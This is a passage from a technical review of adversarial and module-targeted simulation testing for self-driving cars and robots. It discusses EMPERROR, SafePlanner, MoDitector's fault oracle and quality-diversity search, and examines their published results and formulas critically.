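*EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2024) used a more realistic source of errors, a neural network trained to imitate the mistakes of a particular detector, including phantom objects, duplicates and errors that affect several objects at once. The network turns a set of hidden numbers into a list of detections, and different numbers give different mistakes. The search adjusts these numbers by gradient ascent, repeatedly making the small change that it calculates will bring the planned path closest to another road user. It keeps each value within a fixed number of standard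 deviations of its average and penalizes unlikely combinations.

They tested a planner that had learned from human driving. With imitated errors from the detector BEVFormer, its planned path led to a collision in 3.36 per cent of scenes when the hidden numbers were at their averages. The rate rose to 4.47 per cent when the search could move each number by one standard deviation, and to 6.20 per cent when it could move each by three. That last rate is 85 per cent higher than the first, the largest increase for any of the three detectors they imitated. The planner produced each three-second path from recorded data, and no simulated car drove it, so the planner could not correct its path when the next detections arrived.

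To use gradient ascent, the tester must be able to calculate gradients through the planner. Sadeghi and colleagues only needed to run their planner, so their method also works for planners written as ordinary code.

### Would the module upstream ever send that?

The most serious objection to these tests is that the adversary may send the planner inputs that the perception module would never produce, so an engineer could spend weeks on a failure that cannot happen in the full system.

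Sadeghi and colleagues checked this with a statistical model of the detector's errors. The false perceptions in their crashes ranked between the 95th and 99th percentiles for likelihood among real outputs. A high likelihood in this sense does not mean that an error is common. Under a bell curve, the likeliest value for each error is zero, so a run with almost no errors gets a very high likelihood. A real detector hardly ever produces such a run, because some of its hundreds of detections will be off.

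Sadeghi and colleagues could not calculate the total probability of all the error sequences that cause a crash, which is the quantity that matters. They did find that the crashes were isolated, because small random changes to the errors usually made the crash disappear. They had also tuned the software until it survived 100 random samples from the error model in each scenario. At 95 per cent confidence, 100 successes rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent, and they are weaker evidence when the engineer has tuned the software to pass those samples.

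Hanselmann and colleagues compared the errors in their successful attacks with the real errors of one detector on the same recordings. The attack errors were similar in size or smaller. This is good evidence that the individual errors are realistic, but the detector might still never make that combination of errors at that moment.

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, also estimate how probable the failures are. They first trained an error model on a real camera-based detector. The model uses a vehicle's type, position, angle and how much of it is hidden to estimate the chance that the detector sees it. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to set the chance of a missed detection at each step based on the distance to the car ahead. After each batch of simulations, they updated the adversary to favour the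 runs that came closest to a crash, giving more weight to those that were more probable under the error model.

To estimate the true probability of a crash, they weight each crash by

(probability under the error model) / (probability under the adversary).

If the adversary made a run a thousand times likelier than it really is, the run counts as a thousandth of a crash.

In their test, the car ahead braked suddenly and the tested car had to stop in time.

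| How the detector's misses were chosen | Crashes | Estimated probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| By the error model | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| At random, half the time | 77 of 100 | 3 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| By the trained adversary | 52 of 100 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Removing half of all detections caused the most crashes, but those crashes depended on misses that the real detector would hardly ever make. The trained adversary was the better method even though it found fewer crashes, because those it found were far more likely to occur.

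The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ is probably much too low, because the error model treats errors in different camera frames as independent. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that is 99 per cent accurate. The probability that it misses a car in 20 frames in a row is 10⁻⁴⁰ if the misses are independent. But if glare blinds the detector for a full second in one encounter in a million, the probability is at least one in a million. Their model also leaves out weather, time of day and phantom objects.

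Delecki and colleagues avoid much of this problem by disturbing the sensor data instead of the list of objects. The detector then makes its own mistakes, so only the rain has to be realistic. But the tester has to run the detector at every step and trust the physical model. A good way to check a failure found at a later interface would be to rebuild the scene, run the real perception module on it in many kinds of weather and light, and see whether the module ever makes the error.

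*SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars, sets out when an error can do harm. The error must change something the planner uses, such as an object's position or the state of a traffic light. The resulting planning error must change the car's motion, and later control and safety systems must fail to cancel it.

Some implausible failures are worth keeping, because developers update perception modules often and an error that the current version never makes could appear in the next one. Sadeghi and colleagues add that no error model is fully trustworthy, so it is useful to search for failures separately from estimating how likely they are.

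### Leaving the signals alone and choosing the situation

Testers can avoid the problem by leaving every signal intact and choosing situations that exercise the module. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this with the planner in Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software. The planner sorts traffic situations into 14 types, such as following a lane or turning left at traffic lights, and runs different code for each. Kim and colleagues read the code to find which types can follow one another. They found 80 possible transitions and could test 30 of them.

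They combined these with 32 ways another car could obstruct Apollo's car, such as cutting in from the left while braking. A genetic algorithm then varied the other car's position, speed and manoeuvre. All of Apollo ran in the simulator, and a run failed if Apollo's car crashed, stayed still for too long or did not complete its journey or emergency stop.

In 20,635 tests, the car failed 520 times. Kim and colleagues traced the failures by hand to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. In at least 407 of the failures, the car got stuck or did not complete a task, which a test that looked only for crashes would have missed. In one failure, the planner would not change lanes because the centres of the two lanes were 3.88 metres apart and its limit was 3.80. It gave no warning, and the car never reached its destination. In another, the car replanned its route just after its front had crossed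 the line at a stop sign. The planner no longer treated the stop sign as the current situation, so it never removed the virtual wall it had put up to stop the car.

Kim and colleagues patched four of the causes, and those failures disappeared without apparent side effects. This is stronger evidence that the faults were in the planner than a log of its errors would be. The fault is harder to locate in two other failures, where the car hit a stopped vehicle that perception had not reliably detected until it was about 20 metres away. Full braking would have stopped the car in about 6.5 metres, so Kim and colleagues blame the planner, which braked too gently for the sake of comfort. Earlier detection might also have prevented the crashes.

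The tests reached 84 per cent of the functions and 63 per cent of the decision points in the planning code that Kim and colleagues counted as in scope. In a separate nine-hour comparison, SafePlanner found ten distinct faults and random testing found four. Without either the genetic algorithm or the systematic choice of scenarios, it found seven. The differences are small enough that repeated runs might change them.

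*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) reports a long industrial trial of a similar method, used to test obstacle avoidance on ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot made by ANYbotics. The researchers built five simple obstacle courses by hand, including a corridor and a pair of boxes. An evolutionary algorithm, rather than a learned policy, then moved, resized and turned the obstacles to make the robot pass as close to them as possible.

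| Obstacle-avoidance algorithm | Courses generated against | Successful runs | Runs ended by a safety stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A (429 courses) | 40.3% | 42.2% |
| B | A (429 courses) | 71.2% | 7.7% |
| B | B (422 courses) | 68.3% | 11.1% |

The robot and the courses were the same in the first two rows, so the difference comes from the algorithm. Algorithm A had particular trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 metres. It either entered the gap and came too close to an obstacle, or searched for another route until time ran out.

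Algorithm B's 71.2 per cent came from courses that the search had shaped around A's weaknesses. It is fairer to compare each algorithm's result on its own courses, where B still wins easily, by 68.3 per cent to 40.3. Khatiri and colleagues take B's drop from 71.2 to 68.3 per cent as a sign that the search can find each algorithm's particular weaknesses. But a drop of three points over about 400 courses could easily be chance, and on one of the five layouts B did much better on its own courses than on A's. They also did not compare the search with randomly placed obstacles, so the trial doesn't show how much the evolutionary algorithm contributed.

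ANYbotics then used the method for six months. Its engineers generated courses against the navigation software in use at the time and tested four candidates for the next release on those courses. The results are confidential, but eight engineers answered a survey. All eight rated the method effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, although only three had used it themselves. One said they would not release a new navigation algorithm without it. The engineers' main reservations were about realism, since the simulated obstacles were plain boxes and cylinders that never moved, and the simulation had too little sensor noise.

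## Does aiming at a module find more than searching for any crash?

Aiming at a module seems to find more failures of that module, but nobody has shown that it finds more crashes in total. Most of the evidence comes from *MoDitector*, a tool that Wang, Cheng and colleagues built to test self-driving software. It found about two and a half times as many single-module failures as the best of the tools that searched for any crash.

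MoDitector is a fuzzer and does not train a policy. Before each run, it sets the weather and gives every other road user a route and speeds to follow. After the run, it keeps the scenario if that scenario scores better than the one it came from. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, had already targeted perception when testing a complete driving system. MoDitector can target perception, prediction, planning or control.

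### Deciding which module failed

A run is a single-module failure of perception, for example, if it meets three conditions:

- The car crashes.
- Perception makes an error.
- No other module makes an error.

The last two are hard to check automatically because one module's error can carry over into the next. Wang and colleagues therefore try to judge each module given the input it received.

Two of their measures give more weight to nearby objects, using the weight *w* = (*D* − *d*)/*D*, where *d* is the distance to the object and *D* is the range within which perception should detect things. The four errors are calculated at each time step.

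- Perception error = 1 − the average of *w* × IoU over the detected objects. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area where the detected box and the true box overlap, divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes don't touch.
- Prediction error = the largest value of *w* × |*p̂* − (*p* + Δ)| over all objects and all forecast times. Here *p̂* is the forecast position, *p* is where the object really went, and Δ is perception's current error in the object's position. Adding Δ means that the predictor does not take the blame for starting from the wrong place.
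- Planning error = the number of times the car's planned path touches an object's predicted path, Σₙ Σₖ 1[planned car touches predicted object *n* at future step *k*]. The bracket counts 1 if they touch and 0 if they don't.
- Control error = |*p*′ − *p*| + |*v*′ − *v*|, where *p*′ and *v*′ are the planned position and velocity of the car one step later, and *p* and *v* are the actual ones.

A module has failed if its error exceeds a threshold, even for one time step. The thresholds are 0.5 for perception, 0.1 for prediction, 0 for planning and 0.05 for control.

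The perception formula has two flaws as printed. Its distance weight adds error even for perfectly detected objects, so a single car at 60 per cent of the range produces an error of 0.6, above the threshold, even if its box is exactly right. The formula also averages only over detected objects, so an object that perception misses adds nothing to the error.

The oracle checks only the last half-second before the crash, because Wang and colleagues expect earlier errors to matter less. But a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs about 1.5 seconds to stop at 0.7 g. Suppose the perception module fails to detect a parked van until one second before impact, then detects it perfectly. Every path the planner could then choose touches the van, so the oracle attributes the crash to the planner.

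### Scoring a scenario

MoDitector gives each run a score φ, which is higher when the target module makes large errors, the other modules make small ones and the car comes close to a crash:

φ = Σ (target's error − mean error of the other modules) − *d*ₘᵢₙ

The sum covers the time steps in the last half-second of the run, and *d*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest distance in metres between the car and anything else during the whole run.

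Suppose the target is perception, the half-second contains five time steps, and the errors stay constant throughout.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Perception error | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Prediction error | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Planning error | 0 | 2 |
| Control error | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Closest distance | 1.5 m | 0.5 m |

In run A, the other three errors average 0.03, so φ = 5 × (0.7 − 0.03) − 1.5 = 1.85. In run B, they average about 0.70, so φ = 5 × (0.3 − 0.70) − 0.5, which is about −2.5. A fuzzer guided only by distance would continue from run B. MoDitector ranks run A higher because only perception had a large error, even though the car kept further away.

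MoDitector picks higher-scoring scenarios for alteration more often, and the score also determines how much it changes them. It always makes small random changes to the weather and speeds of the highest-scoring scenario in its collection, and always gives the lowest-scoring one new weather, routes and speeds. A scenario with a score halfway between those two is equally likely to get either kind of change.

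### Most module errors do no harm

Before building the tool, Wang and colleagues ran two existing fuzzers that don't target a particular module. AVFuzzer searches for collisions, and BehAVExplor also rewards variety in how the tested car behaves. Each fuzzer ran for six hours, probably on each of four starting situations.

| Tool | Perception only | Prediction only | Planning only | Control only | Other collisions |
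|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVFuzzer | 9 | 17 | 23 | 2 | 47 of 98 |
| BehAVExplor | 6 | 57 | 9 | 3 | 190 of 265 |

Nearly half of AVFuzzer's collisions and 72 per cent of BehAVExplor's were not single-module failures, usually because several modules had made errors. Wang and colleagues argue that an untargeted search tends to keep finding failures in the weakest module. But the two tools' results differ on which module is weakest, and in the later comparison BehAVExplor found more planning failures than prediction failures. The mix of failures probably depends on the search method and the thresholds as well as the car.

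A developer could instead test each module alone and fix the errors, but most of those errors might not affect how the car drives. To see how often such errors cause failures, Wang and colleagues took 100 runs that had gone normally and added random noise to one module's output. For perception, they enlarged, shrank or shifted the boxes around objects. For prediction and planning, they moved points on the paths. The table gives the share of runs that then failed, averaged over three repeats.

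| Module and size of noise | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (10, 20 or 50 per cent) | 3% | 4% | 19% |
| Prediction (0.1, 0.5 or 1 m) | 1% | 17% | 45% |
| Planning (0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 m) | 3% | 15% | 31% |

The published average for medium perception noise is 6 per cent, but the three repeats behind it average 4.

These figures also show how strict the oracle is. Prediction noise of up to 10 centimetres caused a failure in only about 1 per cent of runs, yet the oracle counts a forecast that misplaces a nearby car by 11 centimetres as a prediction error.

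Random noise is also a mild test, because errors that change from moment to moment partly cancel out. Sadeghi and colleagues found false perceptions, some off by only centimetres, that caused crashes because of when they occurred and which vehicle they affected.

The direction of an error can matter more than its size. In the simulated junction crossings by Nascimento and colleagues, rotating the car's view of the traffic by 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, while the same rotation to the left had no significant effect. Missing or phantom detections involving the first car in the cross traffic multiplied the odds by 6.1, but those involving the third car cut the odds to about a quarter of normal. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences to details of the junction, such as the direction of traffic.

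In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), security researchers took representative attacks that fool a car's object detector and tested them on a complete simulated car. None caused a crash or a traffic violation until the researchers redesigned them to account for the rest of the car.

Testing a module alone can also miss real dangers. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) cites work by Haq and colleagues in which several safety violations appeared in simulation but not in offline tests of the network.

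All this supports testing a module inside the whole car, as MoDitector does. It also shows a weakness in MoDitector's score, which rises with the size of the target module's errors, even though a smaller error in another direction might be more dangerous. Only the distance term steers the search towards errors that affect the car.

### The comparison with untargeted tools

The main experiment used Pylot, an open-source driving system with separate modules, in the CARLA simulator. The four driving situations were merging onto a motorway, taking an exit ramp, and turning left or right at a junction without traffic lights. Each search lasted three hours. The table gives the number of single-module failures found across the four situations, averaged over three repeats.

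| Module at fault | Random | AVFuzzer | BehAVExplor | MoDitector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 7.7 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 55.3 |
| Prediction | 23.3 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 75.3 |
| Planning | 34.0 | 29.3 | 34.3 | 71.7 |
| Control | 4.6 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 14.3 |
| Total | about 70 | about 74 | 79.0 | 216.7 |

The preprint and the version published at the ISSTA software-testing conference both give totals of 216.7 and 79.0. But BehAVExplor's total doesn't match its results for the four situations, which sum to 19.6 perception failures and 24.3 prediction failures. With those sums, its total would be about 85, and MoDitector's lead would be about 2.5 to 1 instead of 2.7 to 1.

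Random search did nearly as well as the two untargeted fuzzers. Searching for any crash may be a poor way to find single-module failures. The fuzzers may also have performed worse because they were moved to new software. Their developers had evaluated them on the driving system Apollo, in a simulator that has since shut down, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them. Cheng, Briand and Zhou (2026), who propose a common platform for such tools in *Drivora*, write that moving them between simulators and driving systems takes considerable effort. Cheng also worked on MoDitector.

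The amount of simulation matters even more. MoDitector needs a separate search for each target module, so four modules in four situations take 16 searches, or 48 hours. An untargeted tool needs only four searches, or 12 hours, because the oracle can sort its crashes by module afterwards. Wang and colleagues do not say whether the untargeted tools ran for 12 hours or 48.

- If they had 48 hours, BehAVExplor found 1.6 single-module failures per hour and MoDitector found 4.5.
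- If they had 12 hours, BehAVExplor found 6.6 per hour, and aiming was slower.

The longer time is more likely, because a BehAVExplor run took about 215 seconds and 12 hours would allow only about 200 runs. In the earlier test, 28 per cent of BehAVExplor's crashes were single-module failures. At that rate, 79 single-module failures would imply about 280 crashes, more than one per run. This assumes that the tool ran one simulation at a time and that the oracle had not changed since the earlier test. *MoDitector*'s source code is public, so another group could repeat the comparison with a stated budget.

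MoDitector also had a small advantage from shorter runs, perhaps because more of them ended early in a crash. Its runs averaged 176 seconds, so about 61 fit into three hours, compared with 50 for BehAVExplor. Simulation took 98 per cent of that time, so calculating the module errors added very little.

### The same fuzzer without a target

Comparing MoDitector with reduced versions of itself avoids most of these doubts. Wang and colleagues removed one part of the fuzzer at a time and counted the prediction failures each version found.

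| Version | Prediction failures |
|---|---|
| Complete | 75.3 |
| Scenarios picked at random for alteration | 53 |
| No small changes | 41.7 |
| No module term in the score | 33 |
| No large changes | 27.3 |
| Random search | 23.3 |

When the score measured only the distance to a collision, with no module term, the fuzzer found 33 prediction failures instead of 75.3. This is the best evidence that aiming at a module works, because nothing else about the search changed. Removing the large changes to routes, speeds and weather hurt the results even more, so MoDitector's success also depends on reaching new kinds of scenario, and a targeted score helps little without them.

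The experiment covers only the prediction module and counts only prediction failures. An untargeted search can also find failures of other modules in the same runs. About a third of random search's single-module failures were in prediction. If the untargeted version of MoDitector had a similar mix, it would have found about 66 failures in other modules besides its 33 in prediction, or about 99 in total. That is more than the targeted version's 75.3 prediction failures, although the targeted version presumably found some failures of other modules too.

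Aiming at a module makes most sense for a team that has just changed its predictor and wants to know how the new version fails. A team that wants to find faults anywhere in the car might do better to search without a target and sort the crashes afterwards. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by reporting every crash that each tool found in the main experiment, but they report only the single-module failures.

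### What the count of 216.7 includes

MoDitector's score steers the search toward runs that meet the definition of a single-module failure, and the experiment then counts those runs. The other tools did not target them. Their lower counts show that aiming at a module changed what the search found, but they don't show that MoDitector found more faults an engineer could fix.

Many of the 216.7 failures may be duplicates. After finding a promising scenario, MoDitector makes small changes to the speeds and weather, which is likely to reproduce the same crash. In the motorway merging scenario, it found 28.7 prediction failures in a search of about 61 runs, so nearly half of the runs produced one. Wang and colleagues did not group the failures by underlying fault, whereas Kim and colleagues did so for the failures they found in Apollo.

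The four errors also have different units. Perception error can't exceed 1, prediction error is in metres, planning error is a count, and control error adds metres to metres per second. If the planned path touches a predicted car at ten points in each of five time steps, the planning errors add up to 50, so a change of a metre or two in the closest distance hardly affects the score. Perception errors can add up to at most 5 over the same steps, so distance matters much more when perception is the target. Doubling the number of time steps in the half-second would double the module term and leave the distance term unchanged.

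The score uses the average of the other modules' errors, so it can also be high for runs that the oracle will reject. In the planning example, a prediction error of 3 metres at every step would lower the score by only 5 points out of 50, but the oracle would reject the run because prediction had also failed.

Wang and colleagues found the most failures in prediction and the fewest in control, and they take this order as a ranking of which modules need more work. That ranking is doubtful because a different threshold for any module could change the order. MoDitector also gives other vehicles new routes and speeds at random, which even a good predictor will struggle to anticipate. Wang and colleagues themselves give a simpler explanation for the low control count. Pylot uses a standard feedback controller that is hard to disturb, and changes in traffic don't create the sudden changes of load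 that usually test such a controller.

### Failures that involve several modules

The definition excludes every crash in which two modules made errors, although such crashes may be common. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study by Timperley and colleagues of 221 bugs in seven systems built on ROS, a widely used robot software framework. The failures often involved several communicating components, even when the fix was in a single file. MoDitector's oracle might discard such a failure even though an engineer could repair it in one place.

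The oracle can also discard a crash because of a second, harmless error. A car that is 3 centimetres from its planned position and 3 centimetres per second off its planned speed already exceeds the control threshold. If the car brakes hard just before a crash and lags slightly behind its plan, the run has a control error and can no longer count as a failure of perception, prediction or planning.

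The definition may therefore favour crashes in which the car carried on as if nothing were wrong. Three of the four examples that Wang and colleagues describe fit this pattern:

- While the car turned left, perception placed other cars too far to the left, so it kept accelerating into a gap that did not exist.
- The predictor expected a car on the right to stay in its lane. It cut in, and the tested car kept to its original path.
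- The planner kept to its first path although a safer one was available and the other car's predicted movement should have ruled the first one out.

In the fourth, the planner chose a safe path but the controller was too slow to follow it.

The strict rule makes failures easier to investigate because each has one clear suspect. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that correcting one module might also have prevented some of the crashes they excluded, and suggest extending the tool to combinations of modules. Later work relaxes the rule in other ways. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems with Hypothesis Validation* (2026) looks for the module that best explains a failure, even if others behaved abnormally. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts from a known crash and generates others with the same mechanism, such as a car failing to slow down for a vehicle that partly blocks the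 road.

### Does correcting the module prevent the crash?

Wang and colleagues checked the oracle with counterfactual repair, rerunning each failure and replacing the target module's output starting at its first error in the final half-second. They replaced perception's output with the true boxes and prediction's with the paths the other vehicles had taken in the original run. Planning and control have no single correct answer, so for those modules they made the car brake at once.

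| Module | Failures | Crashes prevented | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.3 | 49.3 | 89% |
| Prediction | 75.3 | 67.3 | 89% |
| Planning | 71.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Control | 14.3 | 14.3 | 100% |

The 100 per cent rates are weak evidence that planning or control was at fault, because braking prevents many crashes whatever their cause. Suppose perception reports a car two metres from its true position and the planner therefore drives into it. An emergency stop would prevent that crash too, even though the error was in perception. Wang and colleagues could have applied the same emergency stop to their perception and prediction failures. If it had prevented nearly all of those crashes as well, the 100 per cent rates would not help identify which module failed.

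The planning result suggests that the crashes were avoidable. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) argues that most methods that search for critical situations create some that no car could handle, then wrongly count the crashes against the software. MoDitector's oracle doesn't check for this because it accepts any collision, but if braking prevents the collision, the car could have avoided it.

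The repair rates for perception and prediction are more informative, because the repair only corrects the car's information and its own planner still chooses the response. They also help assess the flaw in the perception formula. If a crash counted as a perception failure only because some perfectly detected cars were far away, the car would crash again even with the true boxes. The car crashed again in about 11 per cent of cases at most.

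Wang and colleagues say the unrepaired cases may occur because the later modules still make unsafe decisions when they receive correct information. But the oracle had found no error in those modules, so either it missed one or the car could no longer avoid the crash by then.

So many repairs succeeded that I find it surprising, given how late they began. Even at 1 g, half a second of braking slows a car by only 4.9 metres per second and leaves it about 1.2 metres behind where it would have been without braking. That can prevent a crash if the car is moving slowly or if the other vehicle is about to clear its path, but it seems unlikely to work every time on a motorway.

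Some crashes might also not have happened again even without a repair. To rule this out, a tester would rerun each failure several times without the repair and count how often the car still crashed. Wang and colleagues don't report such a test, although they did run CARLA in a synchronised mode that reduces random variation. Sadeghi and colleagues kept the other vehicles' movements fixed in their tests, partly to avoid this kind of simulator variation.

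The driving software can be inconsistent as well. Li and colleagues tested eight open-source driving systems and found that most were not "determinate". A determinate system that can complete a manoeuvre from the start can also complete it from any point along the way. Without this property, a small change in timing could determine whether a run ends in a crash.

### Using the score to train an adversary

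A learned adversary could have the same aim as MoDitector. The following reward is an illustration and has not been tested.

Suppose the adversary steers a pedestrian near a delivery robot, and the tester wants failures of prediction. To avoid mixing units, let *u* be the fraction of time steps in the last two seconds in which a module's error exceeded its threshold. Let *d* be the closest distance between the pedestrian and the robot in metres, capped at 1. The adversary receives its reward at the end of the episode:

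- 10 if the robot fails and only prediction made an error
- *u* for prediction − the highest *u* among the other modules − *d* otherwise.

If the pedestrian passes at 0.4 metres, with prediction errors in 60 per cent of the time steps and planning errors in 10 per cent, the reward is 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.1. If the robot hits her after planning errors in half the time steps and no prediction errors, the reward is −0.5. The reward subtracts the highest of the other modules' error rates instead of their average, so low rates in two modules can't offset a high rate in a third.

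Unlike MoDitector's road users, this pedestrian can react to the robot. She could learn to start walking left, wait until the robot commits to passing on the right, and then turn back.

The adversary could also learn to make the person it controls zigzag. No predictor can forecast random changes of direction, so the adversary would earn its reward without revealing a fault. The tester would need to penalise unlikely behaviour, as adaptive stress testing does, or check whether a better predictor could have forecast the movement.

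A learned adversary might also exploit the flaw in MoDitector's perception formula. Suppose it steers four cars, keeps three of them at 90 per cent of the detection range and uses the fourth to cause a crash. At the moment of impact, even if perception has all four boxes exactly right, its error is

1 − (1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.675.

This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the oracle would report a perception error where there was none. A fuzzer could cause the same false positive by chance, but an adversary trained on the score has more opportunity to learn to cause it reliably.

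Driving adversaries find shortcuts of this kind. *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)* (2020) describes one that, without three of its reward terms, learned to circle in the road at top speed and block the other car. This caused many collisions, but they varied little.

No published experiment appears to compare a learned adversary aimed at one module with one rewarded for any crash, on the same robot and with the same amount of simulation. Moradi and colleagues compared their fault-injecting agent only with random injection. The question is also open for fuzzers. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an untargeted fuzzer that looks for new combinations of traffic situation, driving action and violation. It scored 98.4 for the variety of violations it found, compared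 with 42.4 for the best of the other methods tested, but its search rewards variety. The other methods were random testing, AVFuzzer and DoppelTest. The comparison did not include MoDitector, which shares several developers with the new fuzzer.

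## What does an open-ended search find that a targeted test misses?

An open-ended search can find failures that no single module caused. In one simulated task, a robot arm and a person each worked through their own boxes without trouble until both needed the last one. A test aimed at one module would have discarded that run because no module had made an error. But the search has to continue after it finds one failure, and an adversary that only maximises its reward often stops exploring at that point.

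### Why an adversary repeats one failure

Suppose a simulated pedestrian earns 10 points for any collision and has learned to step behind a reversing delivery robot, which causes a collision nine times in ten. A new trick that works once in twenty at first would earn 0.5 points per attempt on average, instead of 9. Under reinforcement learning, the pedestrian therefore tries the new trick less and less and never gets good at it.

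Evolutionary searches also tend to find similar failures repeatedly. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) tested simulated cars with PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that kept returning to collisions close to those it had already found. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rearranged the scene around a simulated robot arm with CMA-ES, a widely used optimiser that draws tests from a bell curve and moves the curve towards the most successful ones. The failures clustered around a few arrangements.

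Repetition isn't inevitable. The virtual factory worker trained by Huck and colleagues found about as many kinds of collision as random sampling did.

The failure with the highest score may be the least useful. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) gives the example of a person who steadily pushes a robot arm's joystick the wrong way. An adversary finds that failure easily, but real users are unlikely to behave like that. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial cars that spin on the spot to hit the car under test.

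### Rewarding the adversary for something new

One remedy is to reward the adversary for finding failures that differ from those it has already found, as Corso and colleagues did in the pedestrian-crossing scenario.

In *RoboMD*, Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train an adversary to change a robot arm's surroundings, such as the lighting or the colour of the table. The adversary lost 5 points for each consecutive repeat of a change. As described, the penalty would never apply to an adversary that alternated between two known failures.

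PPO spread its choices over 21 possible changes more evenly than two other learning algorithms did, with an entropy of 2.88. But choosing uniformly at random would give ln 21, or about 3.04, so an even spread doesn't show that the adversary found more kinds of failure.

The more ambitious version of RoboMD trains the adversary without running the arm. A neural network places recorded successes and failures on a kind of map, with similar outcomes close together. The adversary moves around the map and is counted as reaching a failure when the nearest recorded run is a failure. Training this way requires fewer resources, but someone still has to test the predictions. For changes absent from the training data, they were 61 to 80 per cent accurate, depending on the task.

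RoboMD's predictions were still useful for repair. Retraining one arm controller on the failures that RoboMD ranked highest raised its accuracy from 68 to 93 per cent. Retraining on all the known failures took about seven times as much data and raised accuracy to only 85 per cent.

### Keeping the worst run in each cell of a grid

In quality-diversity search, the tester chooses a few features that should vary, divides their ranges into a grid, and keeps the worst run found so far in each cell. The best-known version, MAP-Elites, is an evolutionary algorithm and does not train a policy.

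Take the delivery robot again, with the pedestrian's speed and the width of the pavement as features. If the robot passes her at *d* metres, the run scores 1 − *d*, with a minimum of 0, so contact scores 1. MAP-Elites begins with some random runs, then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random and makes a small change to the run stored there. A short search might go like this:

1. A random run has a speed of 0.7 metres per second and a pavement 1.8 metres wide. The robot passes at 0.6 metres, which scores 0.4. The cell is empty, so the algorithm keeps the run.
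2. It changes the run to 0.8 metres per second and 1.7 metres. The robot passes at 0.3 metres. The new run is in the same cell and scores 0.7, so it replaces the old one.
3. It changes that to 1.1 metres per second and 1.6 metres. The robot passes at 0.9 metres, which scores only 0.1, but the run belongs in an empty cell, so the algorithm keeps it.
4. It changes the 0.1 run to 1.2 metres per second and 1.4 metres. The robot hits the pedestrian, and the run goes into another empty cell with a score of 1.
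5. It changes that to 1.3 metres per second and 1.3 metres. The robot hits her again. The cell already holds a run with a score of 1, so the algorithm discards the new one.

| Pavement width | Speed 0 to 0.5 m/s | Speed 0.5 to 1 m/s | Speed 1 to 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 m | empty | empty | 1.0 |
| 1.5 to 2 m | empty | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 to 2.5 m | empty | empty | empty |

A search that kept only its highest-scoring run would have discarded the run that scored 0.1, which led the search to the collision. The grid also prevents near-copies of the fourth run, such as the fifth, from filling the results.

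Researchers usually report coverage, which is the share of cells filled (here 3 of 9), and the QD-score, which is the sum of the scores in the grid (here 1.8).

MAP-Elites makes random changes, many of which don't improve the grid. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) describes later versions that steer the search towards whatever would improve the grid most. These can stall when many failures have the same score. If every run that times out scores 100, a second timeout in the same cell is no improvement, so it gives no information about where to search next.

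CMA-MAE avoids this by gradually raising the score a result must beat in each cell. With a learning rate of 0.5, five timeouts in a row in the same cell count as improvements of 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. Cells with few visits keep a low threshold, so the search drifts towards them.

### A robot arm that stopped at the wrong bottle

Fontaine and Nikolaidis used MAP-Elites to test a robot arm that shares control with a person. The user steers the arm with a joystick towards one of several bottles. The software infers which bottle the user wants and helps move the arm towards it, using hindsight optimisation.

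Each scenario set the positions of the bottles within an area of 25 by 20 centimetres and added five sideways errors of up to 5 centimetres to the simulated user's path. The score was the time the arm took to reach the correct bottle, up to a limit of 10 seconds. The table shows coverage averaged over five searches of 10,000 scenarios each.

| Features of the grid | Random search | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
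|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two bottles; how rationally the user steers | 22.3% | 24.8% | 62.8% |
| Distance between two bottles; error in the user's path | 48.4% | 38.9% | 63.0% |
| Distance to the nearest of two other bottles; error in the user's path | 41.9% | 34.5% | 57.4% |

Random search did badly because evenly spread positions don't give evenly spread distances. Most pairs of random points are a moderate distance apart, so the algorithm rarely tried bottles that were very close together or very far apart.

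MAP-Elites is designed to fill cells, so measuring coverage favours it, much as counting single-module failures favoured MoDitector. In the second row, CMA-ES found worse runs on average, with the QD-scores implying about 7.6 seconds per filled cell, compared with 7.1 for MAP-Elites and 6.4 for random search. CMA-ES concentrated on slow scenarios and covered a narrower range than MAP-Elites.

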